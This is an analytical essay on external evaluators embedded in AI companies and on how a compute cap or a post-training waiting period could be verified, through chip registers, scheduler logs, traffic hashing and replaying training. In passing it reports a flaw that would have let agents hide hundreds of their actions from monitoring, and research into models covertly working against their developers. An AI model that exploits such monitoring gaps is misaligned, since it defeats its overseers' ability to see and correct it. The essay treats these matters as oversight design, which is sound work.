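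The result is good evidence of what happened in one incident, but its explanation of why is less certain, and it doesn't show how common such incidents were. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator already inside the company would have been better placed to test that allegation, or to see the earlier incidents as they happened.

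Over nearly the same weeks, METR and Redwood tried a broader kind of access, each sending one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

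OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it. The report was evidently valuable as advice, and OpenAI said the findings strengthened its safeguards, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the system now works.

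### Anthropic's pledge and its first evaluators

In September, Amodei pledged a more permanent arrangement. The outside team would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions and direct access to staff similar to those of the internal risk-assessment teams. Anthropic would have no editorial control over the findings. It could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not information that was merely unfavourable.

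These limits are reasonable for most safety findings. For pacing, though, the exception for commercially sensitive information could cover much of what evaluators would report, because the size of a training run, the strength of an unreleased model and the amount of research done by AI are all things a company would normally hide from competitors. Evaluators could still publish a bare finding on whether the company had complied, but the contract would need to explicitly bar Anthropic from removing it.

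Anthropic's first concrete step was more modest. Later in September it announced that employees of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company to test safeguards and assess whether models would behave in line with human values. Neither task is a check on pacing. Anthropic pays for this work itself. It said it was also talking to METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money to pilot "elements" of embedded evaluation, CNBC reported in October. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

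### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the four organizations would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

thezvi quotes the terms at length. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

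Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that any follow-up on confidential information must go through OpenAI.

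Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that colleagues had used a model for research during its waiting period. Apollo could publish this if it found usage logs confirming it. If it could not, and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it also means that an evaluator needs access to the underlying records to publish a tip that OpenAI won't attest to.

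METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run, using samples of checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. OpenAI says in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and had asked to analyse internal incidents. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a wider review of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled what it will cover.

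Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that a rule against recursive self-improvement would need to cover. A second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, should examine how test results affect decisions to release models. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of its findings.

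### Whether this is employee-like access

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access to OpenAI was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that interviews are useful because employees point out what evaluators have overlooked.

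thezvi welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. His complaint is that the engagements are short, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he takes to be an embedded evaluator's main job. He also notices that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord's request for independent assessment is a much easier standard to meet.

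OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no settled standards, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that they have a way to obtain company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

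Access to checkpoints from the largest training run is deeper than outside evaluators usually get, but far shallower than an employee's. The critics are right about the pledge, because "employee-like" access has to include at least the ability to talk to colleagues without the company's prior approval. For a pacing rule, the narrow scope would be a problem even if each assessor had perfect access within it, because METR could examine every part of the largest run and still have no way of knowing what OpenAI was doing with the rest of its chips.

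### Who pays, who chooses and who can end it

An evaluator who depends on a company for money has a reason to please it. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose minimum conditions Charnock and colleagues adopt, says that evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the companies they assess and take no payment that depends on the result. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is in tension with these conditions. Anthropic cited the urgency of the work to justify it, and said that funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

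METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. It can afford to refuse such payment because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and a continuous presence at several companies would occupy many of them.

Refusing payment does not remove all the pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report will lose business. A non-profit that does so risks losing access. Goodfire's position is more complicated, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down. thezvi reads the refusal as a sign of good motives, but says the work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI.

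AI companies currently choose their own evaluators. Inspection can still work when the inspected party has some say in who inspects it. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplies its own inspectors, but states must consent to each inspector assigned to them. Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposes that governments license independent verification organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warns that without government oversight, evaluators could become dependent on the big companies and start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, but a company allowed to choose among licensed ones could still choose the most lenient.

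A company's power to end an evaluation may matter more than its power to choose the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses as a way to attract reluctant companies. These clauses would let a company withdraw before evaluators published anything, leaving only a notice that the engagement had taken place. In a pacing agreement they would defeat the purpose, because a company that had broken the rule would be the most likely to use them. A short contract can have a similar effect. When Apollo's four-month contract ends, OpenAI will be able to avoid further questions without dismissing Apollo.

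### The dispute over dismissed OpenAI staff

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes statements from all three. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining staff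 would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also claims to have found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

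Outsiders cannot settle which account is right, since OpenAI has published no evidence and Korbak says it gave him nothing in writing. Evaluation is damaged either way. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' letter, which says Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If his colleagues cannot tell what he did wrong, they do not know what they may safely say to METR. OpenAI's approved list at least makes clear who may talk, but it leaves out everyone else. A better rule would state in writing what any employee may tell an embedded evaluator, and would protect employees who follow it.

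### A checklist for advice and for verification

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for both advice and verification. An adviser helps a company find its own weaknesses, and if the adviser misses an area, the company just gets less help. A verifier gives other people grounds to rely on the company's conduct, so any area closed to the verifier matters because a breach may be there. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI, an auditing organisation founded by OpenAI's former policy research head Miles Brundage, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits. For pacing, the most important boundary is between advice and verification. OpenAI's November agreements are advisory, mainly because of their scope and the company's control over whom the assessors may talk to.

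| Term of access | Enough for advice | Needed to verify a pacing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models and periods that the company agrees to | Every model, training run and use of compute that the rule covers, and a way to look for undeclared ones |
| Records | Data sets that the company prepares | Direct, read-only access to the original logs |
| Staff | People on an approved list | Anyone with relevant knowledge, in private, with protection from retaliation |
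| Internal messages | Not essential | Channels where staff discuss the work that the rule limits |
| Testing | A review of the company's tests, or new tests on selected models | The evaluator's own tests on any covered model, repeated after fixes |
| Refused requests | The company may simply decline | The company gives a reason, and the evaluator may report that the refusal prevented a conclusion |
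| Time | A fixed visit | A continuous presence, or frequent visits with some unannounced |
| Publication | A private report, perhaps with a public summary | A finding on compliance that the company cannot block, with a statement of whether redactions affect it |
| Escalation | A contact at the company | The board, then a public authority |
| Funding | The company may pay | Pooled or public money that does not depend on the findings |
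| Choice and termination | The company chooses and can leave | An outside body appoints or approves the evaluator, and the company cannot end the work early |

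## Checking a limit on compute

Suppose a company has promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and an evaluator has all the access needed to check. The check is much like a financial audit. The evaluator makes an inventory of the company's chips, checks that the job records account for the hours those chips ran, works out which jobs were training, and tests a sample of them. The evaluator then searches for chips and jobs the company never declared, which is harder. A clean result would show only that the company kept to the cap, not that its models had stopped improving, because better algorithms could still improve them.

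*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, separates declared from undeclared compute. For declared compute, the evaluator has to confirm that the company did the work it reported and that this work complied with the rule. Undeclared compute may be hidden work on a known cluster, or a cluster that the company did not report. A company that wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so improving the others adds little.

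The RAND paper deals with rival states, where an evaluator must assume that the chipmaker, cloud provider and developer are working together to deceive. Inside one country, an evaluator can usually trust at least the chipmaker and the cloud provider, which makes the job much easier. For example, AI chips have built-in counters that track their activity, and an evaluator who trusts those counters doesn't need separate sensors to estimate how heavily the chips have been used.

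### From chips to operations

The evaluator starts with a register of every AI chip the company owns or rents, with each chip's type, serial number, location and dates of service. The evaluator can confirm a random sample of entries by visiting data centres, and can find chips missing from the register by checking the manufacturer's delivery records. Baker and colleagues would also trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

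The register shows the most computing the company could have done. For a realistic figure, the evaluator also needs the utilisation, which is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would together do 4 × 10^19 operations a second at 40% utilisation. That is about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, or 3.1 × 10^26 in 90 days. If all the chips were used for one model, they would reach the cap in about 29 days.

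| Utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 58 |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 39 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 29 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 23 |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^26 | 19 |

A wrong guess about utilisation can change whether a training run appears to comply with the cap. A 35-day run comes to 9.1 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation, which is within the cap, but 1.5 × 10^26 at 50%, which exceeds it. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, though large training runs commonly achieve about 50%.

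For a declared run, the evaluator can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes about six operations per model weight for each token, or word fragment, of text. A model with a trillion weights would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The evaluator can compare this figure with the one from the chips, and a large gap between them needs an explanation.

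Some of the gap may come from definitions. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing the result and fetching it later. If chips run at 50% with the repeated work included and 40% without it, the company reaches the cap after 23 days when the repeated work counts and 29 days when it doesn't. Chips also do more operations a second when they work with less precise numbers, so the rule has to specify how to count those operations too.

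Which runs the rule counts together matters even more. Suppose the company uses its 100,000 chips for 10 days to produce training data with an older model, then for 20 days of pretraining and 15 days of reinforcement learning. At 40% utilisation, these stages take 3.5 × 10^25, 6.9 × 10^25 and 5.2 × 10^25 operations. Each is below the cap, but pretraining and reinforcement learning together come to 1.2 × 10^26, and all three to 1.6 × 10^26. Unless the rule specifies which stages count towards a model's total, the evaluator could measure everything perfectly and still not know whether the company had complied. The rule also has to cover abandoned runs, data that several models share, and new models that start from an old model's weights.

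### Making the records add up

Large clusters run on a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs and logs who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. The log should account for every chip-hour as work, maintenance, breakdowns or idle time.

Some lost time is normal because hardware fails. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's figures from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 48 failures a day. An evaluator who found several hundred failures a day in the log would want to see the repair records.

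Because the company controls the scheduler, the evaluator should compare the scheduler's log with evidence that is harder to alter. Electricity meters on the servers show when the chips were busy. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the evaluator then works out how many of those busy hours the declared work would have taken. At 40% utilisation, each chip in the example does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a declared run of 10^26 operations would have taken about 69 million chip-hours. The company has to account for the remaining 147 million.

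This method can miss computation by companies that are more efficient than the evaluator expects. If the run really achieved 50% utilisation, it needed only 56 million chip-hours, and the company could have used the other 14 million for another 2.5 × 10^25 operations. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would have the evaluator assume high utilisation. But then an honest company with inefficient software could not explain all its hours. They suggest using the best utilisation achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the company reach it.

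The evaluator could also estimate operations directly from electricity use, by multiplying energy use by the operations the chips do per unit of energy. That ratio changes with the type of calculation, how often the chips fetch data from memory, and the weather. Meta noticed that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside sensors mainly suit rules that can tolerate a small undeclared share. In the example, a 5% error would be 1.6 × 10^25 operations a quarter, which is about a sixth of the cap but above the 10^25 at which Anthropic proposed that regulation of developers should start.

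Network data offer a further check, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. A single recording device on these connections would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could only record samples. The links between individual chips are the hardest to tap, since some use proprietary technology. For a company audit, the traffic totals that network switches already keep may be enough to show whether a supposedly idle part of the cluster was busy.

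### Telling training from other work

The cap applies to training, so the evaluator has to separate training from serving customers, testing and other uses. Patterns in power use can help distinguish training a model from running one. Baker and colleagues treat these patterns only as supporting evidence, because they are too coarse to establish exactly what a company trained.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder to draw. Much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which on the chips looks much like answering customers. Limits on communication between chips may also slow reinforcement learning less than pretraining.

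An evaluator inside the company can open the job's code and see whether it changes a model's weights. Business records provide another test. For example, a company might say that 60,000 chips served customers throughout the quarter. If each chip can produce 2,000 tokens a second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, the chips could have produced about 930 trillion tokens. Companies keep spare capacity for busy periods, so bills for somewhat fewer tokens would be normal, but bills for only a tenth as many would not be. Baker and colleagues give a cruder example of an implausible claim, in which an AI company says it spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations.

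### Testing a sample

Rerunning all the company's work would cost too much, so the evaluator has to test a random sample. If the company has misreported a fraction f of its records, each randomly chosen record has a 1 − f chance of being accurate. The chance that all n records in the sample are accurate is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, an evaluator who checks a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, that chance falls to 26%, and the evaluator would need to check about 3,000 records to raise it to 95%. The total number of records hardly matters, so sampling is practical even for a company with billions of them.

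The formula assumes that the evaluator recognises every false record in the sample. If the tests catch only half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. What the evaluator samples also matters. Suppose one illegal training run is hidden among 10,000 jobs. A random sample of 300 jobs would include it 3% of the time. But if that run used 10% of the cluster's chip-hours, and the evaluator picks chip-hours at random instead of jobs, 30 picks would find it 96% of the time.

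All of this depends on a complete list. If the company leaves the illegal run off it, evaluators won't find that run by sampling from the list, however many samples they take.

### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

The list could be more complete if it didn't depend on the company to write it. Cankaya and colleagues propose routing every connection between a cluster and the outside world through a device that hashes the passing data. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from its hash, but changing the data would change the hash.

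Only the hashes go to the evaluator. A splitter on the optical fibre sends the company a copy, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The company keeps the full data. Later, the evaluator picks some hashes at random, and the company has to send the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility. The facility reruns the work and hashes the result. If the new hash matches the old one, the company has accounted for that piece of traffic without the evaluator reading it.

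The amount of data behind each hash is a compromise between storage and the work of checking. Hashing every tiny packet separately would make each hash easy to check but produce a huge number of them. With one hash a month, the evaluator would store almost nothing but would have to rerun the whole month's work to check it. Hashing very short pieces also creates a privacy problem, because the evaluator could guess their contents by hashing likely phrases until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

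They estimate, on deliberately wasteful assumptions, that a company running 100,000 chips at full speed to serve customers would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of data a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. This is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and better data handling could cut the storage by several orders of magnitude. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

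Nobody has yet tested the complete device. The group's software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while one typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Faster hardware exists for the separate parts, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar network devices to record the exact time of trades. Rerunning the work exactly is difficult because small rounding differences can change a model's output. These differences also leave some room for hidden messages in the output, which Cankaya and colleagues consider the main unsolved problem.

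The device has a more basic limitation in checking a cap on training. It records only what crosses the cluster's boundary, so it could miss a model that a company trains inside the cluster and doesn't send out. Cankaya and colleagues say that detecting such training requires separate checks on how the chips spend their time.

The traffic record can still help with those checks. Suppose it shows that serving customers took up 70% of the example cluster's chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 30% could have done at most 9.3 × 10^25 operations in the quarter, so no model could have gone over the cap on those chips in that time. The evaluator could reach this conclusion without examining the training. If serving customers took up only half the hours, the other half could have done up to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and the evaluator would have to examine the training itself.

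### Replaying stretches of training

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, present a way to check training by repeating parts of it. They designed it for customers who pay a contractor to adapt an existing model and want to know that the contractor did the work properly. The process has five steps:

1. The customer fixes the starting model, the data, the order in which the model sees them, and all the training settings. A short honest run on several kinds of chip shows how much the results normally vary.
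2. The contractor trains the model and saves a snapshot at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps. At the end, it publishes a hash of all the snapshots, so it cannot change them later.
3. A random draw then picks the stretches of training to check.
4. A committee starts from the snapshot at the beginning of each chosen stretch, repeats the training, and compares its result with the contractor's next snapshot.
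5. If the difference is larger than honest variation would explain, the committee rejects the stretch. The contractor goes unpaid and loses money it had put down as a deposit.

The results never match exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. OVIG therefore compares gradients, the adjustments training would make to the weights next. The committee calculates them for its own snapshot and for the contractor's, using the same batch of data. An earlier method measured the overall distance between the two sets of weights, but small changes to the training showed up more clearly in the gradients.

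Su and colleagues calibrated OVIG on ten types of chip and tested it on four models, for language, images and text classification. They tampered with 200 of 1,000 stretches by skipping part of the data, reusing old gradients, secretly lowering the numerical precision or changing the inputs. OVIG detected all 200. It also stopped an attacker who knew the test and tried to change chosen answers while staying within the permitted variation. Without a check, that attack changed 86% of the chosen answers in the language model.

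In the paper's cost example, the contractor trains for a million steps and saves 500 stretches of the training, of which a committee of five checks 25. This adds 14.3% to the compute used. Saving a snapshot every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts the storage from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes.

If the committee checks 25 of the 500 stretches, it has about a 93% chance of catching a contractor that tampered with 10% of them, but only a 5% chance if the contractor tampered with just one. OVIG makes up for the low chance of detection with the deposit, which has to be large enough that cheating isn't profitable on average. About $490 is enough in the example, but a frontier company that expected an illegal training run to win it a market would have to risk losing vastly more.

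False alarms also become more likely as the committee checks more stretches. They were rare in most tests, but when Su and colleagues calibrated the method on one data set and used it on another, it wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest stretches. If each stretch independently had a 1.1% chance of being wrongly rejected, an honest company would have about a 24% chance of at least one rejection in 25 checks. Under a pacing rule, a rejection should therefore lead to a second look before any penalty.

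These tests fall far short of a frontier training run. The cost example adjusts about 25 million weights in a model with four billion. OVIG also needs the data and their order in advance, but reinforcement learning produces much of its data during training. OVIG offers no privacy, so the committee sees the training data and parts of the model. An embedded evaluator could run the checks on the company's premises, but would then need chips that the company could not tamper with.

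The contractor in OVIG is also tempted to do less work than it promised, whereas a company under a cap is tempted to do more. Replay should catch extra training hidden inside a declared run, because the snapshots would no longer follow from one another. Replay and the chip-hour accounts together can give good evidence about declared runs, but a separate run that the company never declared would not change the replay results.

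### What an insider adds

People inside the company may know about a run that is missing from the records. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to its first Gemini models, according to counts by Baker and colleagues. A hidden run would probably need fewer people, but researchers, cluster managers and senior executives would have to take part or ignore it. Finance and procurement staff might notice the bills. Fewer people may know as AI does more of the engineering.

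An evaluator can show employees the part of the declaration that covers their own work and ask whether it is accurate. Someone who has never heard of a secret project may still know that a cluster listed as idle was busy all month. Baker and colleagues suggest sending many employees to private meetings of the same length, so that the company cannot tell who reported something. OpenAI's approved list of employees for Apollo would rule this out.

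The scheduler logs are more useful to an evaluator who can ask about them. A job with a vague name that uses 20,000 chips may be a test of new hardware, which its owner can explain in five minutes. A mismatch with purchase orders or cloud contracts is harder to explain away. If the company paid for 120,000 chips and the register lists 100,000, it has to say where the other 20,000 are.

An insider at one site still has a limited view, because the local scheduler shows only the clusters it manages. Chips at a subsidiary, a foreign data centre or a partner company may be recorded elsewhere. A partner might also pay for its own chips and share the results under a research agreement with no reference to compute. To check a company-wide cap, the evaluator needs the whole group's accounts and contracts, and the right to visit any site named in them.

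### Compute that nobody declared

The search for undeclared chips can start by estimating how many would matter. At 40% utilisation, about 8,000 chips of the kind in the example could do 10^26 operations in a year. A company with 100,000 declared chips could therefore hide a full-sized run by adding 8% more chips and not declaring them. Far fewer undeclared chips could push a declared run over the cap if it was already at the limit.

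In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much stricter limit. They would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The limit on chips would therefore make it very slow to break the ban using one small set of them, but some training that requires approval could still escape notice.

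Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 8,000 chips for a hidden run would cost about $250 million, not counting buildings and electricity. A company could rent them instead, but the cloud provider would have a record of the customer. An evaluator who can compare the developer's accounts with the sales records of chipmakers and cloud providers has a good chance of noticing the purchase or rental. This comparison requires access to several companies, which none of the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced so far provides.

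Satellite images, building plans and information from suppliers of data-centre equipment can point to sites worth inspecting, but they work best for large sites. Baker and colleagues warn that training spread over many small clusters would be harder to find by inspection, though tracing chips and talking to staff could still work. However, it is much easier to trace new chips from the factory than to find the ones that companies have already bought.

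Within one country, the remaining risk is probably small for a run that needs thousands of chips, because the developer would have to hide the run from its auditors, suppliers and much of its own staff. The same cap is much harder to verify between rival states, because a government that controlled all of these groups could hide far more.

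## Checking a rule about how models are trained and used in research

A company can stay under a compute cap while using its newest model to design the next one. Chip records show how much computation the hardware did, but not whether a model did research that a rule barred it from doing, or whether the program that scored a model's answers could also read its reasoning. Rules about conduct cover these choices directly. To check whether a company followed them, an evaluator mostly reads logs, code and decision records, and asks staff to explain what they show.

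### The waiting period

The most specific public example is the wait that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the company may still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026), so Anthropic could drop the wait without breaking a promise.

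Amodei proposes that legislation require a wait, at first 60 to 90 days, before a new model helps build the next, and that a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the automation of research from speeding out of control and give people time to study the model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

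Critics think the time gained is trivial. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Under the legal version, six waits would total 360 to 540 days, but Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers even those waits "too fast". Häggström's figure is generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress during each wait, when in practice researchers would carry on working with the previous model.

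How much they would lose during a waiting period depends on how much better the new model is at research than the previous one. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, according to Freedom Bunker. This suggests that banning all AI help would slow the company considerably. But a waiting period takes away only the added benefit of the latest model, which METR's finding doesn't measure. Readers can't work it out because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

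### What starts the clock

Anthropic's pledge starts a 14-day wait "after training" before researchers can use a new model, but training has no single end, and the company saves checkpoints throughout. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Read literally, the pledge lets researchers use that checkpoint until the day training ends and then wait 14 days for a slightly better version. A tighter rule would bar every version of the new model from research until 14 days after the last training step.

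Because a company can keep training a model after its wait ends, the rule also has to say when an update counts as a new model. The phrase "advances the frontier" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to Anthropic's best model or the whole industry's. If it means the industry's, a company slightly behind a rival would never have to wait. Amodei's legal version would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so it needs a test for this and someone other than the developer to run it.

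The dates are easy to check if the definitions are clear. The evaluator needs a register of model versions, with a hash of each version's weights and the time of its last training step. That time should match the one in the scheduler's log.

The effect of the wait depends mainly on how often new models arrive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished training frontier models at that interval, a 14-day wait would leave its researchers without the newest one 29% of the time. With a wait of 60 or 90 days, they would always be one or two models behind. Release dates are only a rough guide to when training ended, but they suggest that the legal version would be a different kind of rule, because researchers would never work with the company's best model.

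### What counts as research on future models

Amodei describes AI's part in building AI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. A waiting period removes the need to decide how much automation is too much, but the rule must still define the work it forbids. Anthropic's wording depends on what the research is "aimed at", which an evaluator can observe only indirectly.

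| Use of the new model during the wait | Does it count? | Where an evaluator would look |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing or running experiments for the next model | Yes | Transcripts of the agent's work, and the jobs it started |
| Writing or scoring training data for the next model | Yes, even if no researcher ever opens the new model | Records of which model produced or graded each data set |
| Speeding up the code that trains models | Probably, though Amodei calls some work of this kind mundane | Code changes, and which model wrote them |
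| Making existing models cheaper to serve | Not by its aim, but it frees chips for research | Code changes, and what the freed chips did next |
| Testing the new model for dangerous behaviour | No, this is safety work | Test plans and results |
| Finding weaknesses in the company's security | No, this is security work | Reports of the weaknesses and their fixes |
| Helping customers who build AI themselves | Unclear | Customer accounts |

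The second row is easy to overlook. A new model could spend the whole waiting period producing training examples for its successor, through an automated process that was already running when the period began.

### The logs an evaluator would read

A waiting period is easier to check than a general ban on a line of research, because a model has to run on chips to be useful, while an idea in a researcher's head leaves no record. In its first two weeks, a new model probably runs on a limited number of machines, and requests to it pass through the company's own software.

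The evaluator would first check which people and automated agents had permission to use the model, and on what dates. The request log then shows who used it. If nobody on the research teams had permission and the log has no requests from them, the evaluator needs to examine only the exempt users. The relabelling flaw that METR found at Anthropic is a reason not to trust the labels in these logs.

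Comparing the log with the chip records could reveal use missing from the log. Suppose the scheduler shows that the new model ran on 1,000 chips for the full 14 days. If each chip can produce 2,000 tokens a second, together they could have produced about 2.4 trillion tokens. Idle time would explain some shortfall, but if the log contained only a tenth of that amount, the evaluator would want to know how the chips had been used.

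Two practices that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would help check this rule, although the company proposed them for other purposes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the first, which is to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers the second, which is to make every later use of a misaligned model easy to trace, including any data it generated or scored, so that the company can remove the model's influence. The same tracing would show whether a model had contributed to its successor's training data during the wait.

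### Separating safety work from capability work

The exemption for safety work is the hardest part of the rule to check because the same research can improve both safety and capabilities. A required share of compute for safety is hard to police for the same reason. A better method of reinforcement learning may make a model both more honest and better at writing code. A tool that lets alignment researchers run twice as many experiments would do the same for anyone else who used it.

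Companies already sort their work in this way. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August 2026, it left many workloads paused and prioritized moving safety and alignment workloads to the new, more secure systems. Such sorting is practical, but it gives every team a reason to describe its work as safety work. Job titles don't help much either. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. Someone who ran pretraining experiments last month may now run very similar ones for a safety project.

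One remedy is for the company to register its exempt projects before the timed period begins, listing who will use the model, what they will use it for, and what they expect to produce. The evaluator can then check a random sample of the sessions against what the company registered.

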